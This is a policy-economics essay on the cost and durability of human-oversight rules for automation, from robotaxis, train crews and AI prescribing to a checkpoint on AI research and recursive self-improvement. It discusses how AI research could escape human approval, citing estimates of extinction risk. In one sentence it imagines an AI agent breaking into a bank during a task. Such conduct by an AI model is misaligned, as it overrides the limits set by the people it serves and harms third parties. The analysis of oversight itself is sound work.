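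Voters might accept that exchange. In a 2026 poll by a road-safety campaign group, which the Assembly's paper cites, 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless lorries, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about driverless vehicles.

### One person for many robotaxis

California has allowed cars with nobody at the wheel on its roads since 2018. By September 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, was making more than a million passenger trips a month there. People still help from a distance, and the new rules distinguish between remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver takes over some or all of the driving. A remote assistant doesn't steer, but can advise a car when it can't handle a situation, give it a new goal or tell it to come to a safe stop.

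California's DMV originally proposed that both remote drivers and assistants should hold a special permit. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants need training and an ordinary driving licence. The DMV has told legislators that a foreign licence counts, so companies can employ assistants abroad.

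One assistant can look after many cars if they rarely need help. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes. The requests would keep fewer than seven people busy, so ten assistants could handle them comfortably. But if a power cut made every car ask for help at once, those ten assistants would have 2,000 minutes of work, and the last car would wait more than three hours.

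During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the car is doing. Cars may still have to wait for help after the call is answered, as the Assembly's paper lists no limit on how many cars one assistant may cover.

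Nobody is fighting hard over the requirement for remote staff because they cost so little compared with drivers. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, 1,000 taxi drivers cost $25,000 an hour and ten remote assistants cost $250. Removing the drivers captures 99% of the possible saving and removing the assistants would add only the last 1%, so the requirement will probably last. But a company has little commercial reason to employ the 67 assistants it would need to clear those 1,000 requests in half an hour.

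On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction. On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction incident caused no collisions or injuries.

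Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). It was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides this year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Remote assistants are a weak protection against this kind of mistake, because a car that doesn't detect that a road is closed won't normally request help before driving into it.

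Until April, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In 2023 it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after a series of incidents. It revoked Cruise's permit that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company was accused of hiding part of the video. The DMV can now limit a company's roads, hours or number of cars. California no longer has a general requirement for a driver, but the DMV can order a company to put a person back in the vehicle.

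Waymo's overall safety record is much better than the ban might suggest. Its published data show about 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 100 million driverless miles. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because human drivers in America average only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a fair comparison would need a much longer record. Waymo's cars could also call on remote assistants, so the record can't show how safe they would be without them.

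### Two people on a train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the crew and the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, required at least two crew members on most trains. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

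A disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 led to the rule. A lone engineer had parked an oil train for the night without setting enough handbrakes. It rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Later that year an oil train hit a derailed grain train in North Dakota, and its crew of several people helped keep the fire from getting out of control.

Two accidents can't show that a second person generally makes trains safer, and the FRA has struggled to find better evidence. It proposed a crew rule in 2016 while admitting it had no reliable statistics on whether a second person helps. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, it withdrew the proposal for that reason and also tried to override state crew laws. Another court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA started again with a new proposal. It received around 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them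 in favour.

By 2024 the FRA cited longer trains and a rise in the share of accidents caused by human error alone, from 38.5% in 2013 to 45.6% in 2022. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in dissent that nothing connected those accidents to crew size. She has a point, since the share would also rise if human error caused as many accidents as before while broken rails and faulty equipment caused fewer. The majority replied that major accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, so a regulator needn't wait for enough of them to produce conclusive statistics.

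The rule allows one-person trains in several cases. Smaller railways can continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They can also start new ones by notifying the FRA, provided the trains carry no hazardous materials. The locomotive must have an alerter, a device that stops the train if the engineer stops responding. The largest railways need the FRA's approval, which requires showing that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

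Under that test, the missing statistics count against the railways. In 2019 the rule failed because nobody had proved that a one-person crew was more dangerous, but now a large railway must prove that such a crew is at least as safe. If the FRA approves an operation, the railway must report safety data every year, which could eventually provide some of the evidence that both sides lack.

The FRA put the cost at $6.6 million over ten years, but it left out the second person's wages because it reasoned that railways could avoid them by applying for approval. Its 2016 estimate, which included extra labour, was up to $27.7 million. Both look very low if large railways would otherwise have moved to one-person crews. If they could do without 10,000 conductors who cost $130,000 a year each (a hypothetical figure), they would save $1.3 billion a year.

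A conductor adds very little to the cost of moving each container, though. If she costs $60 an hour and her train pulls 200 containers at an average of 25 miles an hour, a 500-mile trip takes 20 hours and she adds $6 per container, compared with about $320 for a lorry driver. If driverless lorries start to take freight from the railways, the railways will probably blame the crew rule, as they blamed firemen in the 1960s. But dropping the rule would save them only about a fiftieth of what the lorry firms had saved by going driverless.

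The politics have changed since 2019. The second Trump administration defended in court a rule the Biden administration wrote. The engineers' union, BLET, gave the administration "full credit" and now wants Congress to require both a certified engineer and a certified conductor by law. An Act would be harder to undo than a regulation, and it would protect the conductor's role as well as the number of people. According to the court, the second person doesn't currently appear to need to sit in the cab.

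Opponents still object to the two-person crew rule. NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from a taxpayers' campaign group, argues that one-person crews already operate safely and that Congress has refused to set a minimum crew size. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that the railways' trade associations are considering their options. For now, the largest railways run every mainline train with at least two people, so the requirement is holding in practice as well as in law.

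### Prescriptions, scans and insurance denials

Outside Utah's pilot with Doctronic, American law still generally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In the pilot's last phase, a doctor reviews only 5–10% of renewals afterwards. Up to September, the AI completed fewer than 70 requests a month on average. At that volume, the doctor would review between three and seven renewals a month, which would take less than 15 minutes at two minutes each.

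Checking only a 5–10% sample nationally would cut the number of full-time doctors needed in the earlier example of a hundred million yearly checks from about 1,850 to between 93 and 185. Doctronic and Utah's AI office want to move toward sampling, over the medical licensing board's objections. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, so the requirement held in practice then, but the agreement schedules its removal.

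A bill in Congress would go further, allowing AI systems to issue new prescriptions as well as renewals. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if its state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it.

Rules on who can read a medical scan vary by the type of scan. For mammograms, federal regulations require a qualified physician to interpret the images, and she must read at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. This minimum helps keep her in practice, which a rule requiring only her signature would not. American clinics perform roughly 40 million mammograms a year. If each takes three minutes of a radiologist's time at $250 an hour, reading them costs about $500 million a year. The Swedish trial cut readings from two per woman to about 1.1, but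 most American clinics already use only one reader, so they can't save much unless the law changes.

Machines already read some other scans alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the system tested in the 900-person trial of screening for diabetic eye disease. It refers patients with signs of disease to a specialist and tells the others to return later for another test. ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, writes reports on chest X-rays it judges normal and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

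In both cases, people concentrate on the patients the machine has flagged. This saves the most labour because most patients are healthy, but it leaves nobody to catch a disease the machine has missed. IDx-DR missed about one case in eight in its trial. That may still be better than no test at all, which is what many people with diabetes get.

State laws that reserve insurance denials for a clinician differ in how much they require the clinician to do. California's, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

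Arizona's wording addresses a real problem, because a doctor's signature alone would satisfy a law that required only a doctor's decision. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) found that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated system. They rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, which at that rate is about 100 hours of work. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

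Weak review can save an insurer money on both doctors' time and claims. Suppose its software proposes 100,000 denials a year. If doctors spend ten minutes on each at $150 an hour, the reviews cost $2.5 million. If they overturn one in ten, and the average claim is $1,000, the insurer also pays out another $10 million. Only the $2.5 million is a resource cost, since the $10 million is a transfer to patients who should have received it anyway, but the transfer gives the insurer four times as large an incentive to rush the reviews.

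The same conflict exists in a federal trial of AI in Medicare, the health programme for older people. In the trial, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies screen requests for certain treatments and receive a share of the money Medicare saves. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request, but she works for the company that profits from refusals. Insurance-review laws are holding, and doctors and patients support them because it is easy to identify the patient who loses out, but nobody can tell from the law alone whether the reviewer opens the patient's file.

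### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers far more kinds of work than the other requirements, but it doesn't apply yet. It requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to monitor the system, override its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

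High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and border control, as well as AI safety features in products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 requires people to approve individual cases only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities.

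Elsewhere, oversight has to be in proportion to the risk, which leaves a wide range of possible costs. Suppose a company uses AI to sort 10,000 job applications. If a recruiter who earns $40 an hour spends two minutes on each, the work takes 333 hours and costs about $13,300. If she instead watches the system for a day and looks into anything odd, it costs $320. Article 14 doesn't clearly rule out the second arrangement. The technical standards that should help firms decide how much oversight is enough weren't ready by the original deadline.

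A company can sometimes avoid Article 14 altogether. The Act doesn't treat a listed use as high-risk if the system only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a person's assessment, and poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The exemption makes sense for software that sorts documents into folders, but it also gives firms a reason to describe their AI as an assistant to a human decision-maker, even if that person accepts nearly everything it suggests.

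The delay gives stand-alone systems 16 more months, until December 2027, and AI built into regulated products another year, until August 2028. The 2024 Act exempted most systems put on the market before the rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If that cut-off moves with the new dates, some systems sold during the delay may never have to meet Article 14.

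Until then, EU data-protection law gives people some protection. Since 2018 it has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and has generally let that person ask for human intervention. But the right to ask helps only people who know about it, and only after the decision has been made. No company has yet had to show that its overseers meet the standard in Article 14, so there is no record of whether they catch mistakes.

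| Requirement | Status in late 2026 | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in heavy lorries, California | Dropped, with testing conditions; union suing | Rides along for the first test phase |
| Remote staff for robotaxis, California | Kept, with new duties | Helps many cars from a distance |
| Two-person train crews, US | Kept; court upheld the rule in August | Still works on the train |
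| Doctor's approval of renewals, Utah | Narrowed in stages for one company | Reviewed every order as of July; later a 5–10% sample |
| Physician reads mammograms, US | Kept | Reads the images, sometimes with AI |
| Clinician decides insurance denials, several US states | Kept | Makes the final decision, sometimes in seconds |
| Article 14, EU | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Has no duties under it yet |

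## What would a human checkpoint in AI research cost?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which parts of their research a person must approve. A law that made this decision for them would cover only a few firms, but its economic cost could spread much further than the cost of a rule about trains or mammograms. This is because better research makes other industries more productive and speeds up later research.

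An industry's Domar weight understates the damage from slower research because it counts only what the industry sells this year. Any number of firms can use the same idea at once, inventors rarely collect everything it is worth to those users, and much of the benefit comes years later.

### The idea production function

Economists estimate that later damage with an idea production function, which links research effort to growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a standard version:

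g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is productivity and g is its growth rate. R is research effort by people or machines, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as productivity rises.

If research effort grows steadily, productivity eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3 for this ratio, so research effort has to grow about 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1%.

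Research and development makes up about 3% of the economy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025). By Hulten's theorem, a rule that wasted a tenth of this work would cost 0.3% of GDP. But with λ at 1 and β at 3, the same rule would leave productivity 0.9% lower after ten years and eventually 3.5% lower.

A rule that stops research effort from growing does far more damage. Suppose AI would double research effort every two years, but a law requires a person to approve every experiment, and the approvers can handle only twice as many experiments as today. Productivity initially grows 1% a year.

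| Years from now | Productivity gain without the law | Productivity gain with the law | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% | None |
| 5 | 12% | 8% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 54% | 16% | 25% |

The law causes no loss for two years because research hasn't yet reached the limit. The loss then grows quickly because each year's missing ideas add to those already lost.

The effect could be even stronger in research on AI itself, where better AI means more research effort. If machines do the research, R rises with A, and growth speeds up whenever the ratio λ/β is greater than 1. The estimate for the whole economy is 1/3, but Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, where the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year.

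Suppose AI software takes 12 months to double in efficiency, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into ten years, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the process even without human approval. If a person has to approve each doubling before work on the next begins, and approval takes a month, only 18 doublings fit into ten years. If approval takes three months, only 11 do. The one-month approval adds 8% to the time for the first doubling but 50% to the time for the eighteenth.

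Trammell and Korinek warn that the high ratios may overstate how much research within each industry contributed, since ideas from elsewhere also helped. AI systems may also need data from the real economy, or experiments that have to run one after another. In either case, requiring human approval would slow research less than these figures suggest, because research would often be waiting for something else anyway.

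### Bottlenecks in automated research

Benjamin Jones had already studied such limits with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, whose later essay describes weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises that work's conclusion that idea-generating AI could in principle make growth infinite, but hard-to-improve parts of the economy hold it back.

In the task model that Trammell and Korinek take from that work, automation raises growth partly by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, they can put twice as much work into each one. Growth can continue at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A law that reserved certain tasks for people would end this process once only those tasks were left.

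Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper applies the same reasoning to a single laboratory or field. His idea production function is

progress = c × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all research tasks)^(1/θ),

where Z is whatever the research is trying to improve, such as the speed of a chip or survival after a heart attack. φ shows whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and r is the amount of each research task that gets done. θ is negative, and the further it falls below zero, the more one slow task holds back the rest. In his main examples θ is −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

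With θ at −1, infinitely capable AI can speed up research by at most

1 ÷ u²,

where u is the share of today's research costs that goes on tasks the AI doesn't do. People account for about two-thirds of those costs, and machines, buildings and materials for the rest.

| What infinitely capable AI does | u | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the work that isn't human today | 0.83 | 1.44 times |
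| All of the work that isn't human today | 0.67 | 2.25 times |
| That, plus a quarter of human research tasks | 0.5 | 4 times |
| That, plus 90% of human research tasks | 0.067 | 225 times |

On these figures, even infinitely capable AI would have to take over more than half of human research tasks to make progress ten times as fast. The first row allows for telescopes, particle accelerators and other equipment that better software can't replace. Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design most, because nearly all the work in those fields is thinking. He expects it to speed up drug development much less. AI research falls somewhere between these extremes, since much of the work is programming but experiments need scarce computing power.

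The table's figures also depend on the laboratory spending the money it saves on more of the remaining tasks. If a law reserved a tenth of human research tasks for people, and the laboratory couldn't hire more people, AI could make research at most 15 times faster (1 ÷ u) instead of 225 times (1 ÷ u²). A checkpoint of this size would therefore slow research little while AI only doubles its pace, but a great deal if AI could otherwise make it hundreds of times faster.

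Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks keep growth finite. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A permanent legal requirement could prevent automation from advancing that fast.

### How much of the work is still human?

AI already writes most of the code at Google, but people are still involved in most code changes. In October 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported that AI wrote over 75% of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The 88% counts changes, so it doesn't show how long engineers spend on each one. Human developers also review the AI's code across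 the company, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google's AI laboratory, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks.

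Both statements can be true. AI can help design, train and debug a model while people remain the slowest part of the process, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence because it comes from an assessment of the research process, while Kavukcuoglu gave his view in an interview.

OpenAI's agents can do a growing share of research tasks alone. In October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*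 that the company still calls people "central to AI development".

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, points to a similar division of labour. Public models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time, but they still lag on judgment. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that works best when a computer can check the answer. This method is much harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

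METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models.

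Unlike these estimates of what has already happened, claims about what happens next are forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one could still appear. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

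*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company and assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down much. It therefore can't show that a checkpoint would fail, but it suggests that one might have to be in place very soon.

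### Proposals to restrict automated research

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

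Both proposals go further than a checkpoint, which lets work continue once a person has approved it. Lawmakers would also need to define what the narrower ban covers. If it covered any AI that helped build a better AI, it would cover much of what Google's programmers do every day. If it covered only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having someone click "approve" a few times a day. Lawmakers could instead name the decisions that a person must make, such as whether to start a large training run.

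AI companies have made looser promises. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu said Google would never fully drop human oversight. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) says people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company is working towards an automated researcher by March 2028, which it says will work under human supervision.

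Neither promise is binding or sets a minimum amount of human involvement. Google could keep its word with a single overseer, and OpenAI describes its current practice without saying that it will always continue.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, has a more precise trigger. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she believes it already has. But a threshold for the pace of research does not itself require a person to approve any of it.

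### Is a checkpoint here worth its cost?

The first argument for a checkpoint is that few places would need one. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and training them takes large data centres that are hard to hide. If a government employed 100 expert reviewers at $500,000 each to approve the largest training runs, their pay would total $50 million a year, or about 0.02% of the nearly $205 billion that Google's parent company plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

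The stakes are also unusually high. A doctor who approves the wrong renewal may harm one patient, but a flaw in an AI system that designs its successors could spread to every later model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a rapid transition would probably kill everyone. Others think this is very unlikely, and there are no past cases to settle the question.

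A rough calculation shows how much a checkpoint's value depends on the amount by which it reduces the chance of disaster. Suppose it delays by one year discoveries that would raise output by 10%, which costs a tenth of one year's GDP. If a disaster would halve GDP for 20 years, preventing it would save ten years' GDP. Ignoring any discount for later years, the checkpoint would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. A much smaller reduction would be enough if the disaster would kill everyone. The checkpoint would not be worthwhile if reviewers would have approved the dangerous model anyway.

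The strongest economic objection to a checkpoint in AI research is that it could slow growth. Most checkpoints slow one industry, but this one could delay better software, medicines and machines everywhere. Restrepo lists science as a bottleneck for the same reason. OpenAI adds that automated researchers could work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI, so a checkpoint could delay these protections as well as the risks.

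However, estimates of this cost are mostly forecasts. Economists know that research has raised productivity, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the research. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, automation takes decades to change growth much.

Faster research may not bring proportionally faster growth. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI at first leads firms to attempt more radical innovations. Beyond a certain level of automation, rivals overtake each new product so quickly that firms can switch to smaller, safer improvements, and growth may slow. If the real economy worked like this, a checkpoint that slowed every firm equally could reduce growth by proportionally less than it reduced research. This is a possibility in a theoretical model, not a finding about AI companies.

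Rivalry is a more immediate problem. Suppose two equally advanced laboratories can each double their models' efficiency every six months, and a checkpoint halves one laboratory's pace. After two years, the unrestricted laboratory's models are 16 times as efficient as they were at the start, while the other's are only four times as efficient. As with other checkpoints, a national law wouldn't bind foreign rivals.

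Enforcement would also be difficult. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, including interviews with about 15 employees, but it couldn't use the company's internal systems freely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government inspector could have a legal right to see such evidence without publishing it. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the redacted evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret much of it.

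A law that applied only above a certain pace of research would therefore be hard to enforce. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. Inspectors could more easily check whether someone had approved a particular training run, because the computing it uses leaves records. They would still need to find out whether that person understood the AI's plan, and the experiments with radiologists give little reason to assume that they did. Smaller experiments would be even harder to supervise. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI matched the human brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

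## Can oversight be placed where few will fight it?

No government could afford to have a person review every decision AI makes, so it has to choose where people are needed most. Acemoglu and Lensman model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, every industry that uses it suffers damage, some far more than others, and some can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is to let the industries that could do the least harm adopt the new technology first and the more dangerous ones later.

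An industry should switch once its potential damage, as a multiple of its output, is below

L = α + (ρ − g₂) × [(α − e^(−q))/(µλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g₁)].

Here α is how well the new technology suits the industry, q measures its lead over the old one, and g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. People discount the future at rate ρ. µ is the probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is how quickly the danger would appear, and η is the chance that an industry can't switch back.

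In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, µ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, half the industries would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology grows 2% a year. If the new one grows 2.6%, the safest industries switch after about 18 years under the formula, and the most dangerous after about 43. If it grows 3.8%, they switch after 9 and 59 years. A faster technology is worth adopting sooner where it is safe, but it can also do more damage, so dangerous industries should wait longer.

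These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, here 4%, so it can't cover the faster scenarios for AI. It also treats delay as almost harmless when growth is high, because the benefits last practically forever, but a delay could harm someone who needs a new medicine this year.

The model has no human checkpoints, but a checkpoint could reduce η, the chance of getting stuck, by keeping people who know how to do the work. If oversight halved that chance, the most dangerous industries could switch to AI after about 34 years instead of 43. By this reasoning, a good checkpoint lets an industry adopt AI sooner.

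### Why one rule for everyone falls short

If a government taxes the new technology at the same rate in every industry, the firms that bear the least harm themselves will still switch to it first, whatever the rate. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax works fully only if the industries that could do the most harm are also those whose firms would suffer most from that harm.

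A separate tax for each industry would solve this. As a share of output, it should be

µλη × (δ − γ) ÷ (ρ − g₂),

where δ is the total damage and γ is the part that firms bear. If the total is five times output and firms bear one-fifth of it, the tax starts at 143% of output in the slower example, which is effectively a ban. After 40 years without a disaster, it is 23%.

Few governments could estimate the damage in each industry. A cruder policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and leave the others free. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, when firms bear only part of the harm, some policy of this kind is better than no regulation. Adding a uniform tax generally improves the policy further.

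They assume, however, that people learn about the danger just by waiting, whereas Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes that people learn only by using the technology. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it for a while and no harm appears, that chance falls to 11%. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 20%, so a ban that lasts until the technology is proven safe may never end.

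This is a good argument for a human checkpoint over a ban, because work continues and the reviewer can record what goes wrong. Gans goes further and finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That finding is less reassuring when nobody can undo the harm. Gans's own history of nuclear power also shows the risk of getting stuck with an early choice. American companies built light-water reactors because the navy had chosen them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run and probably safer.

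### Check the input or the final product?

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should usually tax what consumers buy, not the inputs firms buy from one another. In the earlier example, where an economy with a GDP of 100 spends 20 on freight, a 10% tax on freight would raise about 2. A 2% tax on the shops' goods would raise the same amount and increase prices about as much, without giving shops a reason to use too little freight.

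Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, stress that this result requires constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output and competitive firms make no profit. Otherwise, a tax on inputs could reach profits that a tax on goods would miss. Jacquet and Lehmann, in *Generalized Production Efficiency*, add that the result depends on whether taxes can compensate people whose incomes fall. If a government can't compensate lorry drivers, requiring firms to keep some of them might be defensible to support their incomes, but that isn't a reason to call the requirement oversight.

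A checkpoint uses up labour, which a tax doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the same distortion can still occur. If a law requires a person to check AI drawings that a builder buys but not those the builder makes, builders will make more of their own, even if those are worse. A check on the finished plans covers both kinds of drawings equally, and the builder waits only once.

The case for checking late fails when the harm comes from making or using the input. Calthrop (2003), in *On Green Production Taxes*, uses an input-output table to study inputs such as fuel, pesticides and freight. If the government has set its other taxes well, the best tax on such an input is the harm per unit divided by the cost to society of raising a dollar of revenue. If a lorry trip does $10 of harm and raising $1 costs society $1.25, the tax should be $8. Taxing groceries instead would make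 people buy less food but give grocers no reason to use fewer lorries.

AI causes many harms upstream. An agent that breaks into a bank while researching a report, for example, has done the damage before the customer opens the report. If a thousand products use the same AI model, testing the model once for $200,000 is also much cheaper than spending $2,000 to test each product. Products would still need their own tests for faults that appear only in a particular use.

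### Four designs and what they cost

The cost of a check depends even more on how often the law requires it. The table uses hypothetical prices to compare the yearly cost of four designs at three volumes of work.

| Design | 1 million cases | 100 million cases | 10 billion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case, at $5 each | $5 million | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Approve only irreversible or very large actions (1 in 1,000), at $100 each | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
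| Audit 9,500 random cases, at $50 each | $475,000 | $475,000 | $475,000 |
| Renew permission to operate every two years, at $2 million a time | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible or very large actions puts careful reviewers where a mistake would do the most harm. But it does nothing about small errors that add up, and firms can evade the threshold. If payments above $10 million need approval, a firm can split a $12 million payment in two, so the rule has to count linked payments together.

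Random audits are good at catching companies that routinely skip a safeguard. An audit of 100 files will almost certainly catch a company that skips it in every case, but has a 90% chance of missing a company that skips it in one case in 1,000.

Periodic renewal requires the company to show that its system still works, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it fails. The old permission remains valid during the assessment, so work can continue. But if permission expires because the regulator is late, a company with $1 billion in annual sales loses about $83 million in sales for each month of delay, and it will complain forcefully to politicians. It would fight much less if a late decision only meant ten times as many audits, which would cost about $400,000 a month.

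Combining the last three designs costs about $11.5 million for 100 million cases, compared with $500 million for approving every case. The combination would miss an ordinary mistake that harms one patient, so it suits work where such mistakes are easy to correct.

### Making a requirement less worth fighting

A government could pay the reviewers itself. Firms would then save no wages by removing them, and reviewers wouldn't depend on the companies they check. The government would also have to pay for some idle time so that reviewers can start checks quickly, because firms will still fight a free check that takes a week. But a legislature can weaken a publicly funded check by cutting its budget, without repealing anything. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a draft Senate bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking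 military AI, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

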